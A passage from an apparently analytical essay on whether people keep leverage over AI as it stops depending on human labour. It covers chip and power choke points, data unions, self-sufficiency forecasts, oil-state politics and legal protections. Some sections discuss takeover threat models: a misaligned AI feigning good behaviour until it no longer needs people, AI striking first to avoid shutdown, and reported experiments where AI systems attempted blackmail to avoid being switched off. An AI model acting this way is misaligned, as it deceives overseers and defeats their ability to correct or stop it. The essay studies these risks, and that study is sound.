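| Electricity | Power station and grid staff | Minutes to days, depending on backup | Generators and batteries on site |
| Construction | Building workers and drivers | Weeks to months, for new capacity only | Other sites; later, robots |
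| Maintenance | Technicians | Weeks to months, as faults build up | Spare machines; later, robots |
| Fresh data | Writers, publishers, specialists and users | Months to years | Data that AI generates |
| Money | Investors, lenders and customers | Weeks for a start-up, years for a rich company | Profits from other businesses |
| Legal permission | Governments, courts and local councils | At once, if they enforce it | Another country or state |

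Chip-making has the tightest choke points. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell these machines to China, which has held back Chinese chipmakers for years. Withholding one product can slow a country's AI industry. But the Dutch government acted under pressure from the United States, which wanted to keep its advantage over China. A choke point gives leverage to whoever controls it, and that is often not the public.

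A power cut would disrupt AI systems soonest, but grid workers would find it hard to cut off data centres without also cutting off hospitals. AI companies are also becoming less dependent on the grid. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed gas turbines beside its data centre in Memphis and ran them for months before the county granted a permit in July 2025. The turbines were already running when residents objected, though the residents believed the law supported them.

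A strike by technicians would take longer to work. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the training 419 times in 54 days. Software handled nearly all of them, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Somebody still had to replace the broken parts, but during a strike a data centre with enough spares would lose capacity gradually instead of stopping.

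AI companies also need investors and paying customers, at least for now. This could change if machines made most of what other machines needed. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy growing as fast as possible would produce mainly machinery, materials, energy and factories. The owners of such an economy could sell mostly to one another, so a consumer boycott would do them little harm.

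### Opposition to data centres

People who live near a proposed data centre can obstruct it without doing any work for its owner. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns in the United States, estimated that opponents blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. It estimated that projects worth $98 billion were blocked or delayed in the next three months. Heatmap, an energy news site, counted at least 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024.

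These figures probably exaggerate how much computing capacity the campaigns prevented. Most of the money in the first estimate was for projects that opponents had only delayed, and a company that cancels one project can build another elsewhere. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a plan to bring a large data centre called Project Blue into the city, where it would have used city water. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits, with a cooling system that needs much less water.

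The campaigners had won a concession about water, not about AI. Many opponents of data centres worry about noise, water or electricity bills. A developer can often satisfy them without changing what the computers will do.

Binder doubts that even governments could stop an automated economy for long. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another, and if the United States gave them up, China might not. This is a good argument against expecting a permanent halt, but the power to delay is still valuable. In an economy that doubled every year, a company that lost a year would have half the capacity of a previously equal rival. The faster AI grows, the more a company should be willing to concede to avoid a delay.

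This leverage could also outlast people's jobs, because it depends on councils and courts rather than labour. It would disappear if governments stopped enforcing council and court decisions against the companies that supplied their revenue and weapons.

### Withholding data

AI developers need people's writing, pictures and expert knowledge, but each person's contribution is tiny. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) describes companies collecting much of this material through billions of seemingly low-stakes exchanges of data for services. Information is also cheap to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. A journalist who refuses to license an article will probably achieve nothing if the same facts appear on another site.

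Vincent and colleagues therefore want journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users to pool their rights and appoint representatives to negotiate for them. The representatives could ask for payment, reports on how a company uses the data, or limits on what it builds with the data. For this to work, the group would have to stop companies from getting the same material elsewhere without permission. It would also need legal protection, because competition law may treat publishers who agree on a price as a cartel. Vincent and colleagues ask governments to clarify which joint ventures are lawful.

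A protest on the discussion site Reddit showed how little power people have when they don't control access to what they have written. In June 2023, volunteer moderators closed more than 8,000 forums, mainly because new charges for access to Reddit's data would put popular apps out of business. Reddit said it was unwilling to give valuable data to large AI companies for free. It kept the charges and warned moderators that it could replace them if they did not reopen the forums. The next year it licensed its data to Google, reportedly for about $60 million a year, in a deal that the people who had written the posts had no part in negotiating.

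Website owners have more control, and many are using it. A 2024 audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, found that within about a year, website owners had fully restricted at least 28% of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used collection of web text. However, many of these restrictions are only instructions to the programs that collect text, and a program can ignore them.

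Authors did better in court, where Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a claim that it had downloaded pirated copies. But the judge had already ruled that training on books was lawful if the company had bought them. The authors' leverage therefore came mainly from the piracy, and a developer can avoid such claims by buying one copy of each book.

Refusing to supply new data doesn't remove what a model has already learned, so it matters most for news, recent research and skills that nobody has written down. Even there, developers can reduce their need for data from people by having AI generate practice problems, check its own answers and learn from its mistakes. Cotra expects future systems to need far less data to learn a new skill. If she is right, a data union formed soon would have much more bargaining power than one formed in ten years, and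 would benefit from asking for long contracts.

### What self-sufficiency means

*Self-sufficiency* is the point at which AI systems and their machines could maintain and extend themselves without human work. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if, were every person to die suddenly, it could keep making more copies of itself until it reached physical limits. The population includes the robots, chip plants, mines and power stations that the AI systems would need.

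Whether AI systems still need people depends on what companies have installed as well as on what AI can do. An AI system might know how to run a power station but still rely on people for repairs. If they stopped doing them and there were no suitable robots, the system could lose power before it built any.

It helps to separate three thresholds:

1. **Running for a while.** The systems keep working until a fault, an empty fuel tank or a broken part stops them. A data centre with its own power might manage days or weeks today.
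2. **Repairing itself.** The systems replace everything that wears out, so they can continue at the same size.
3. **Expanding.** The systems also find materials, build new plants and increase their numbers. This is self-sufficiency in the full sense.

Making more copies does not prove that AI systems have passed the third threshold, because at first they could make their software more efficient and fit more copies on the same chips. A system that could repair its robots and buildings but could not make chips would slowly shut down as its existing chips failed. Long-term survival therefore requires most of the industries needed for growth, though on a smaller scale.

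A strike could outlast the first threshold and still succeed. After the second, strikers could slow AI's growth but not shut it down, and after the third they would have nothing left to withhold.

### When it might happen

Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years and is more likely than not to do so by early 2036. She assumes companies will automate physical work and software at the same time, and that AI will become much more intelligent. She also expects the industry to adopt new abilities within a couple of years, since AI companies are keen to automate and face fewer rules than businesses that serve the public. Lee thinks the chance of AI becoming self-sufficient within 20 years is less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

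Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, defines the stages in between by how much output would fall if people left an industry. At *adequacy*, machines could just about make progress without them. At *parity*, losing the AI would slow the work more than losing the people. At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left, so a strike would help the employer.

Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. The production of chips, power and everything else that AI runs on would reach these stages later, as companies built the machines and spread AI through more workplaces. If this order is right, AI researchers could lose their leverage before electricians do.

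Binder estimates how fast an automated economy could grow, but not when one will arrive. Binder uses US government data on what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 to calculate that physical output could double roughly every year. The calculation assumes that machines do all the work and that nearly all output goes into further growth, but it requires no new technology. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months. Starting from today's factories, however, total production would take several years to double, and electricity generation would take about four.

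Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy needed more workers, because people could move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. Even if output did grow that much, people wouldn't necessarily lose their leverage. If the remaining tasks were choke points, a strike would stop 20 times as much production as before.

### Why skill at desk work is not enough

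An AI system could outperform every lawyer and programmer and still be unable to replace a broken electrical transformer. Lee gives three reasons to expect a long gap between the first ability and the second.

Current robots lack the touch and precise grip of a human hand. They also break down too often, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal from cuts. Much of the knowledge needed to run a chip plant is held by people who have learned how one particular machine behaves. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants.

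Cotra and Binder think lack of intelligence is the main limit on what robots can do. Binder points out that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with simple two-part hooks. If a person can do skilled work through a crude machine, a sufficiently capable AI system should be able to do it too. Cotra adds that companies will pay to train AI on the work of chip plant technicians, because chips are in short supply.

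Binder's examples are good evidence that AI doesn't need perfect hands, but weaker evidence about reliability and cost, since a nuclear laboratory will pay for repairs that a mine could not afford. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks by replacing labour at $30 an hour, but it would have to work around the clock without expensive breakdowns. If it replaced one person working 40 hours a week, it would take 25 weeks, not counting the cost of repairs.

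The number of robots also matters. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, including 542,000 installed that year. Most of these machines repeat a narrow set of movements. The research firm Omdia estimates that only about 13,000 humanoid robots were shipped in 2025. If production doubled every year, manufacturers would have built about 27 million by the end of 2035. That is in the range of Cotra's guess for the number of people AI now needs, but it assumes that no robot wears out. If each lasted only a year, about 13 million would be working at that point.

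Software can spread much faster than hardware. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* notes that a company could run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it finished training it, but would need years to make millions of robots, even from a perfect design. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same limit for AI itself, because a developer can use a new ability widely only if it has enough computing capacity, which depends on power, cooling and buildings. Better algorithms reduce the capacity needed, but AI would still need all three.

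### People as the hands of AI

People could lose their leverage long before AI becomes self-sufficient. Forethought expects an early stage in which AI directs human workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes AI drawing up designs and managing the people who build them. Lee and Cotra discuss a version in which an AI system instructs workers who wear cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do.

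The AI would still need people for physical work, perhaps tens of millions of them, but it would not need anyone in particular. Someone who follows instructions through an earpiece is easy to replace, unlike a technician with 20 years' experience, and the system giving the instructions could also detect any talk of a strike. Lee hopes people would refuse to work this way, but they might find that hard if it were the best-paid job available.

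The number of people AI needs also matters. Ten million people cannot all be loyal to an AI system or afraid of it, but if AI needs only a few hundred, an owner can pay them well, and a hostile AI system might find enough people who are willing to help or can be coerced. Cotra therefore wants researchers to track this number. To assess the public's leverage, it would be just as useful to know how quickly an employer could replace each person.

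### An AI system that has to wait

The target of disruption might be a *misaligned* AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers never intended. Such a system would have a practical reason not to destroy people while it depended on them. If it killed the people who ran the power stations, for example, it would soon lose power and shut down.

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI agents could not yet operate independently long enough to escape human control. They also could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers for copies of themselves. AI agents have since become better at long tasks, but AI systems still need people to supply their chips and electricity.

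A misaligned system in this position could bargain, or it could behave well and wait. People would find either hard to tell apart from genuine good behaviour. The system has more reason to wait if it expects to become less dependent on people. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues that this could happen in stages. Its example is machine industry in space, which could slowly reduce an AI system's exposure to human interference without a war on Earth. A settlement on Mars would take decades or more, but a system that doesn't age could wait for it.

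*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes *power to* do things from *power over* others. A scientist who discovers a cure for cancer gains power to do many things, and so do the patients. But illegitimate power over someone comes at that person's expense. Arguments that AI will seek power usually rely on the fact that money, energy and technology are useful for almost any goal. These are forms of power to, so it does not follow directly that a more powerful AI system would leave people with less power.

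Bales describes three ways people could still lose. AI might control what they do (*domination*), take away what they need for a good life (*incapacitation*) or leave them with no say in the direction of civilisation (*disenfranchisement*). Disenfranchised people could be comfortable, for example if they kept the Earth while AI systems used the rest of the galaxy.

Domination is most likely in what Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone", where AI is strong enough to control people but still wants their labour or fears their interference. This seriously complicates the idea that being needed protects people. Slave owners needed slaves and controlled them for that reason. Likewise, a target that takes people's power relevance seriously may lock them up.

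Beyond the zone, AI would neither need people nor be threatened by them. It might leave them alone, particularly if its goals were modest. But a system whose goals called for as much energy and land as it could get might take what people needed without trying to control them. Bales considers the arguments that AI would have such extreme goals speculative, and thinks it is still unclear how likely radical disempowerment is.

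### Fighting or trading

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein use game theory to ask what people and AI would do if each could seriously harm the other. They set aside AI systems that people can easily control and those that could overpower humanity without risk. In the remaining cases, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is an attempt to disable the other side permanently, which for people could mean switching an AI system off or retraining it.

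| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000; AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0; AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The figures are invented, but their order matters. If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. If it doesn't, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Attacking is better in both cases, and the AI faces the same choice. In this *prisoner's dilemma*, both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

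A promise not to switch the AI off would not reliably solve the problem, because people might break it as AI became more capable, and the AI would know this. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. For example, people could then trade computing time for a vaccine, in deals small enough for a court to enforce. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth more than the 5,000 a side would gain from a successful attack, so both sides would have a reason to keep trading.

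This result is more fragile than it looks. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more deals were necessary. But if each deal has a 0.1% chance of being the last, the expected total from trading is only 3,000, however long the two sides hope to continue, and attacking yields more. Peace also depends on each side trusting the other not to attack. Even with contracts, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading.

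Self-sufficiency makes that trust harder to sustain. If people expect the AI to stop needing them in five years, they have a reason to act against it before then, and it has a reason to act first. This is another commitment problem, because the AI cannot easily prove that it will keep trading with people once it no longer needs them.

Salib and Goldstein reply that trade could continue even after AI became better than people at everything. They give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She would lose $500 in legal fees by doing so, so she is better off paying Betty, an accountant, $300. In the same way, an AI system that was short of chips might hire people to look after its servers so that it could use its computing time for something more valuable.

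They accept that this fails if energy is what AI lacks, because people need energy too. An AI system that could do the same work as people with less energy would have no reason to share energy with them. AI companies are currently short of both chips and power, so it isn't clear which case is more likely in the future.

Even if the trade continues, it may give people little leverage. Betty can't charge more than $500, because Alice would then do the work herself. If AI made it cheaper for Alice to do that, Betty's maximum price would fall too, possibly below what she needs to live on. Like Borretti's striking podcasters, people could have pleasant jobs and still be unable to demand much.

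Bales adds that an AI system might prefer trade because force is risky. People could retaliate with the help of AI systems they still controlled, and rival AI systems might join them. In that case, both people's capacity to cause harm and the value of their work keep the trade peaceful.

### When people cannot switch it off

People also depend on AI, and as that dependence grows, their threat to shut it down becomes less credible, because a shutdown would hurt them.

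OpenAI experienced this on a small scale in August 2025, when it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from its chatbot. Some users had grown attached to the model and complained, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired it in February 2026, when very few people were still choosing it. The users' resistance delayed the shutdown by about six months, even though newer models were available and no hospital or bank depended on the old one.

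A failure of ordinary software gives some idea of how disruptive a sudden shutdown of AI systems could be. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some hospitals postponed operations. Most affected organisations still had staff who knew how to do the work with paper or other systems. If AI had replaced those staff years earlier, restoring services without the AI would have been much harder.

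People can use AI for important work without losing control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that they may still be able to make the decisions, replace the system or change the arrangement. The danger is that they gradually lose these options and cannot get them back. If many institutions rely on the same model, they may all lose these options at once, and no hospital or agency could then borrow a working alternative from another.

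People are likely to come to depend on AI sooner than AI stops depending on people. An office can come to rely on AI within months if it dismisses the people who used to do the work, while AI may need people for decades to build its power stations. During that period, each side could badly hurt the other by withdrawing. But the electricians and chip engineers who could stop AI would also suffer if it stopped, because they would have to get by without the banks, phones and hospitals that had come to depend on it.

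## Whether rights can last without leverage

The electricians and engineers who keep AI running are a small minority. Pensioners, children and people too disabled to work already cannot stop anything by withdrawing their labour, yet in rich democracies they have pensions, schools and legal protection. If these rights can last without anyone's leverage to support them, losing power relevance might do the rest of the population little harm.

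### People who have rights but cannot strike

Pensioners' votes explain their position more directly than Borretti's view that they owe it to the workers and soldiers who uphold the existing order. In July 2024 the British government announced that it would stop paying a winter fuel allowance to about 10 million pensioners. The governing party did badly in local elections the following May, and in June the government restored the payment to about 9 million of them. Ministers expected to face another election and to leave office if they lost it, so the pensioners did not need to disrupt anything.

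Children cannot vote, and their gains seem easier to reverse. In 2021 the US Congress temporarily increased its payments to parents, and child poverty fell to 5.2% on a measure that counts such benefits. Congress let the increase lapse, and the rate rose to 12.4% in 2022. Congress has never let Social Security, the main pension scheme, lapse. But workers pay into Social Security and feel they have earned it, so voting power may not be the only reason for the difference.

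Most children also have parents who will fight for them. Those without such parents have often done badly, even in democracies with laws meant to protect them. In 2009 an Irish state commission reported that severe physical abuse had been widespread for decades in the country's church-run industrial schools, which took in many children whose parents were poor, dead or absent.

Disabled people have sometimes created leverage of their own. In April 1977 about 150 protesters, most of them disabled, occupied a federal building in San Francisco for more than three weeks, until the government signed rules against discrimination that it had delayed for years. They relied on allies, including the Black Panther Party, for food, and on officials being unwilling to drag people out of their wheelchairs on television.

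By August 1941, Nazi Germany's "T4" programme had murdered about 70,000 disabled patients in gas chambers. Relatives complained, and the Catholic bishop of Münster denounced the killings from the pulpit. Hitler halted the gassings that month. Historians disagree about how much the sermon mattered, but the regime was fighting a war and had reason to avoid unrest among Catholics with sons in the army. Doctors went on killing patients less visibly, with drugs and starvation.

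Foreign aid is a better test of what norms achieve alone, because the people who receive it cannot vote in the donor country and rarely have relatives there. The American programme against HIV, which began in 2003, has saved an estimated 25 million lives, so goodwill can do a great deal for people without leverage. But in 2025 a new administration cancelled more than 80% of projects at USAID, the main American aid agency, and closed it within six months. The HIV programme survived in a reduced form, but its patients had no way to make the government continue it.

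### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, predict that governments will come to treat their own citizens with similar indifference. Like 80,000 Hours, they think a government looks after people because it needs their taxes and fears losing power.

A rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue, has less reason to invest in its people. It needs enough people to get the oil to a port, and educating the rest brings it little extra money. Drago and Laine argue that AI will give every government that adopts it widely the same incentives. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplied about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies came to dominate a government's budget as oil dominates Saudi Arabia's, Drago and Laine would take this as a sign that the "intelligence curse" had taken hold.

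Drago and Laine argue that the state would have no incentive to pay for schools, though they accept the common reply that parents will always want human teachers. They expect the curse to be worse than its oil equivalent for two reasons. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. An oil state also still needs human soldiers and officials, whom AI could replace.

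The comparison depends on the evidence about oil, which some writers overstate. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, says that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens. Saudis and Omanis do lack a say in who governs them, and the research on oil is mostly about that.

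### Does oil keep dictators in power?

The modern statistical debate began with the political scientist Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. It found that countries whose oil exports made up a larger share of their economy scored lower on a ten-point scale of democracy five years later, after allowing for income, religion, OECD membership and earlier score. It estimated that being as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lower a country's score by 1.5 points.

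Ross suggested three ways this could happen. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support. It can also pay for a larger army and secret police. And growth based on oil may not produce the educated, specialised workforce that has bargaining power against an elite. Exports of food and other crops did not have the same harmful effect. They bring the state less money and employ more of the workforce, so this result fits the idea that rulers who need many workers have to share power.

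According to a footnote in the paper, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when Ross compared each country only with itself over time. Oil states may therefore have been undemocratic for older reasons, such as their colonial history.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, examined this possibility using data back to 1800. They also compared each country with itself over time and found no evidence that oil or minerals held back democracy. They judged that at most eight of 53 countries that relied on natural resources might have suffered a resource curse.

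Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced economically significant amounts of oil before 1918, so the first century of data could show little about oil's effect. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies took most of the profit. Governments then nationalised their oil industries and began to collect the money themselves. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. Many oil states did become somewhat more democratic, as Haber and Menaldo had observed, but other countries democratised further and faster.

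Researchers still disagree about whether oil harms democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found that oil had no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy and freedom. By contrast, *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* found that countries' democracy scores were flat in the ten years before their oil production peaked and rose over the next twenty. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus that oil harms democracy in general, but substantial evidence that it stabilises authoritarian rule.

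That is a narrower finding than the intelligence curse requires. It suggests that AI revenue would help existing dictators survive, but provides much less evidence about whether such revenue would turn a democracy into a dictatorship.

Oil seems to have become a political problem when governments, rather than companies, started to receive the profits. This also creates a difficulty for anyone who hopes to tax AI and share the proceeds. There may be nothing to share without a large tax, but a government that collects one would be in the same position as those oil-funded governments and would no longer need its citizens' money.

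### Why some oil states are generous

Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar oil and gas income per person between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat ruled each country throughout that period. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, attribute the difference to the Omani rulers' fear of an organised left-wing rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s. The rulers used schools and clinics to draw support away from it.

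In their statistics on oil states around the world, secondary-school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in the 15 years after a mass movement began trying to overthrow the central government than in oil states without such a movement. The results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist rebellions did not have this effect, perhaps because better public services don't satisfy people who want their own country. Threats to governments without oil did not have it either, because those governments could less easily afford both soldiers and schools.

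Oman is therefore poor evidence that rulers look after people who have no leverage. The state needed little of its citizens' work, but some of them could threaten to overthrow it. Eibl and Hertog expect such welfare to last, partly because cutting it would give opponents a cause to rally around. This protection also depends on people being able to organize against the state.

Drago and Laine doubt that people could repeat Oman's experience under advanced AI. Surveillance and drones would leave rulers with little to fear, and a regime that had bought off its people could return to repression. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while handing over a small share can trigger it. AI that made rebellion hopeless would also remove this reason for rulers to be generous.

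### Norway's institutions and its workers

Norway is the usual counterexample. It was a stable democracy with honest officials and a critical press before it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. By 2025 it had saved more than $1.7 trillion in a public fund, over $300,000 for each citizen, according to Drago and Laine. They cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not.

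Guyana started from a weaker position. ExxonMobil found vast oil deposits off its coast in 2015, and democracy there has since deteriorated. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* attributes this more to long-standing political tensions than to oil, and suggests that the parties' commitment to democratic norms may matter more than expert management of the money.

Good institutions can survive a windfall, but Norwegians did not lose their leverage when they found oil. Drago and Laine list Norway among the states that get most of their earnings from resources, yet by their own figure oil supplies only about 30% of government revenue. Much of the rest comes from taxing what Norwegians earn and spend. About half of employees belong to a union. In July 2022, offshore workers began a strike that threatened to cut gas exports by more than half, and the government intervened to end it on the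 first day of the strike.

Ross's results do not settle the matter either. In his model, a $10 billion oil find lowers a poor country's democracy score by 0.93 points and a middle-income country's by only 0.16. The difference is arithmetic, since $10 billion is a much larger share of a poor country's economy, so it is not evidence that richer countries have sturdier institutions. Norway shows that a government with a source of money besides taxes can remain accountable to people it still needs, but nobody has yet observed a democracy whose government needed neither its people's taxes nor their work.

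### Elections and courts

British pensioners could rely on their votes because ministers accept election results. If a government stopped accepting them, somebody would have to force it out. In December 2016 Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled the Gambia for 22 years, lost an election and refused to leave office. He left the next month, after neighbouring countries had sent troops across the border. The voters' decision prevailed because foreign governments were willing to use force on their behalf. If Jammeh had commanded an army of machines, those governments might have decided not to intervene.

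AI could also make elections more binding. Human officers sometimes side with a president who has lost. Machines that reliably obeyed the law would take orders from the winner, and a defeated president could not bribe them or appeal to old friendships. This would work only if the people who trained and updated the machines were honest, or if none of them could change the machines alone. The public would not need the power to disrupt, but it would depend completely on how the machines were designed.

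Constitutional courts are meant to protect people whom the majority would rather ignore, but they have no troops. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock, despite court orders to admit them. They got in safely after President Eisenhower sent about 1,000 paratroopers. In Poland in 2016 the government itself disliked a constitutional court ruling and refused to publish it. The judges could do nothing more, and the government stayed in power until voters removed it in the 2023 election.

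A court can settle a dispute between two parts of a state when at least one of them will enforce the ruling. It can do little against a government that is united and controls all the force. Dividing control of automated police and soldiers between several institutions could therefore protect rights even if ordinary people had no leverage. But this protection would still depend on the institutions' own leverage, and they might cooperate at the public's expense.

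### Owning a share of the machines

If most income comes from machines, people could live on the profits from machines they own. But much of the capital that will displace workers does not exist yet, so they cannot buy it in advance. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) therefore models a government that taxes AI's owners and pays the proceeds to households. In that model, if the AI economy is large enough, even a very wasteful transfer turns a 50% fall in a household's consumption into a 250% gain.

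This is a strong argument that generosity would be cheap. But the model assumes that the government imposes the tax and passes on the money. A government that could make its people rich at little cost might still not do it, as happened in Equatorial Guinea.

People who owned shares directly, instead of relying on a transfer, would still need officials and courts to act against anyone who ignored their ownership, because a share certificate does not give its holder physical control of a robot. The oil companies had contracts, but most of them lost their fields in the 1970s to governments that controlled the territory.

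*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) applies the same reasoning to an AI system that is indifferent to people. The system wants zinc that people own, and it can buy or steal it. If it steals the zinc, people can accept the loss or pay to recover the zinc and punish the system. Suppose the zinc is worth $10 million and recovering it would cost $4 million. People would recover it, so a system that expected this would do better to buy. If the system's defences raised the cost to $15 million, people would lose less by giving up the zinc, and the system would steal it. People might still pay to punish the first theft to deter later ones, but only if they could afford to do so repeatedly.

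*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes using property to discipline AI, through companies that people would own and AI systems would run. The systems would need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so the threat of a fine would give them a reason to obey the law. This proposal, too, requires somebody who can take the money or the computers away.

People can also lose income from something they own collectively while elections and independent courts keep working. Since 1982 Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, when the fund was worth tens of billions of dollars, the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the constitution did not guarantee the payment.

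### Spending power

People without jobs would not gain leverage as customers if the money they spent came from a tax on the companies they bought from. Companies need customers, but this spending would give them no reason to support the tax.

Suppose a company pays $100 in tax, the government gives the money to a household, and the household spends it all on the company's products. If these cost $60 to make, the company gets its $100 back but ends up $60 worse off than if it had not been taxed. It would do better to make something for another company or for its owners. Binder thinks firms could come to trade mostly with one another, and so do Drago and Laine. Spending power therefore cannot guarantee people's income, because it depends on whatever does.

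### Goodwill

Goodwill differs from the other replacements for leverage because nobody has to enforce it while it lasts. A ruler who wants people to live well will keep paying their pensions after they lose the power to disrupt. Goodwill is therefore the most direct answer to the loss of leverage, but it leaves people with no remedy if the ruler's attitude changes or a worse ruler takes over, as the patients who relied on American aid found.

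Some rulers' goodwill may outlast their need for people. When established democracies ended conscription, men kept the vote, and many politicians sincerely believe that everyone counts equally. But beliefs change with circumstances, and a government that depends on its citizens has practical reasons to keep believing this. It is hard to know how much of the belief would survive if the government no longer needed them.

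An AI system successfully trained to care about people might be more dependable than a ruler in that it need not grow old, become corrupt or hand over power to a selfish heir. But developers cannot yet reliably train systems to care about people. Arbel and colleagues point to experiments in which AI systems attempted blackmail to avoid being switched off, and warn that the problem of giving AI the right goals may never be solved. And if a system is loyal to its owner, everyone else still depends on the owner's goodwill.

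### Would people lose their power without a fight?

The argument so far assumes that people become weak and only then discover whether anything protects them. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this order is unlikely. In *Why do we need social singularity?* he criticises the gradual disempowerment thesis and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. He argues that both describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition.

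He traces this to a habit of treating technology as the force that moves history and people as onlookers. The scenarios contain many feedback loops in which one loss leads to another, but none in which a loss makes people angry and they reverse it. They also assume that present attitudes will continue, although people respond to what they think is happening as well as to what is happening. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. Similarly, a belief that AI is about to take everyone's job could start a political movement long before AI was able to do so.

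Jedlička thinks an organised movement against AI is as plausible as the bloc of workers who would defend the industry. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers of 1811. Some people may also resist because they feel AI restricts their freedom, while others may grow attached to AI companions and side with AI. Outcomes would differ between countries. The European Union, with its stronger welfare states and worker protections, might adjust more peacefully than the United States.

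He calls the possible result a "social singularity", a break in the development of society that people cause by expecting advanced AI, whether or not it arrives. Their reaction has to be strong enough to change how companies develop AI or how governments control it, so protest alone would not qualify. A prediction that AI will make people powerless could then turn out to be false because it led them to prevent that outcome.

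This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline. The strikes at Samsung and the campaigns against data centres show that people resist while they still have something to withhold. But Jedlička does not estimate how often such resistance succeeds, and his own examples are discouraging. He acknowledges that the direct impact of the Luddites and the Swing rioters was often short-lived. He also accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, which can delay change for decades or fix a society's path permanently. Unrest, he concedes, might come only after a long, gradual decline.

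Gradualists reply that resistance has to succeed while people still have leverage. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* concludes that legislatures should pass redistributive taxes before governments lose their incentive to do so. Because of the commitment problem, those taxes would also have to be hard to repeal.

Timing also makes resistance harder. The people who lose their jobs first have the strongest grievance but the least labor to withhold. Those who still do essential work have leverage, but may be earning more than ever, like Samsung's memory workers. Resistance would be strongest if essential workers acted on behalf of people who had already lost their power, before suffering much themselves.

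However, rules about who controls automated armies might last if people secured them before the armies existed. Jedlička notes that early choices about a technology can be hard to reverse, as when a British law of 1846 settled which width of railway track would become standard.

### Which protections stand on their own

For each replacement, the table shows who would act if those in charge stopped complying, and whether that action depends on ordinary people's ability to disrupt.

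| Protection | Who would have to act | Does it rest on people's leverage? |
|---|---|---|
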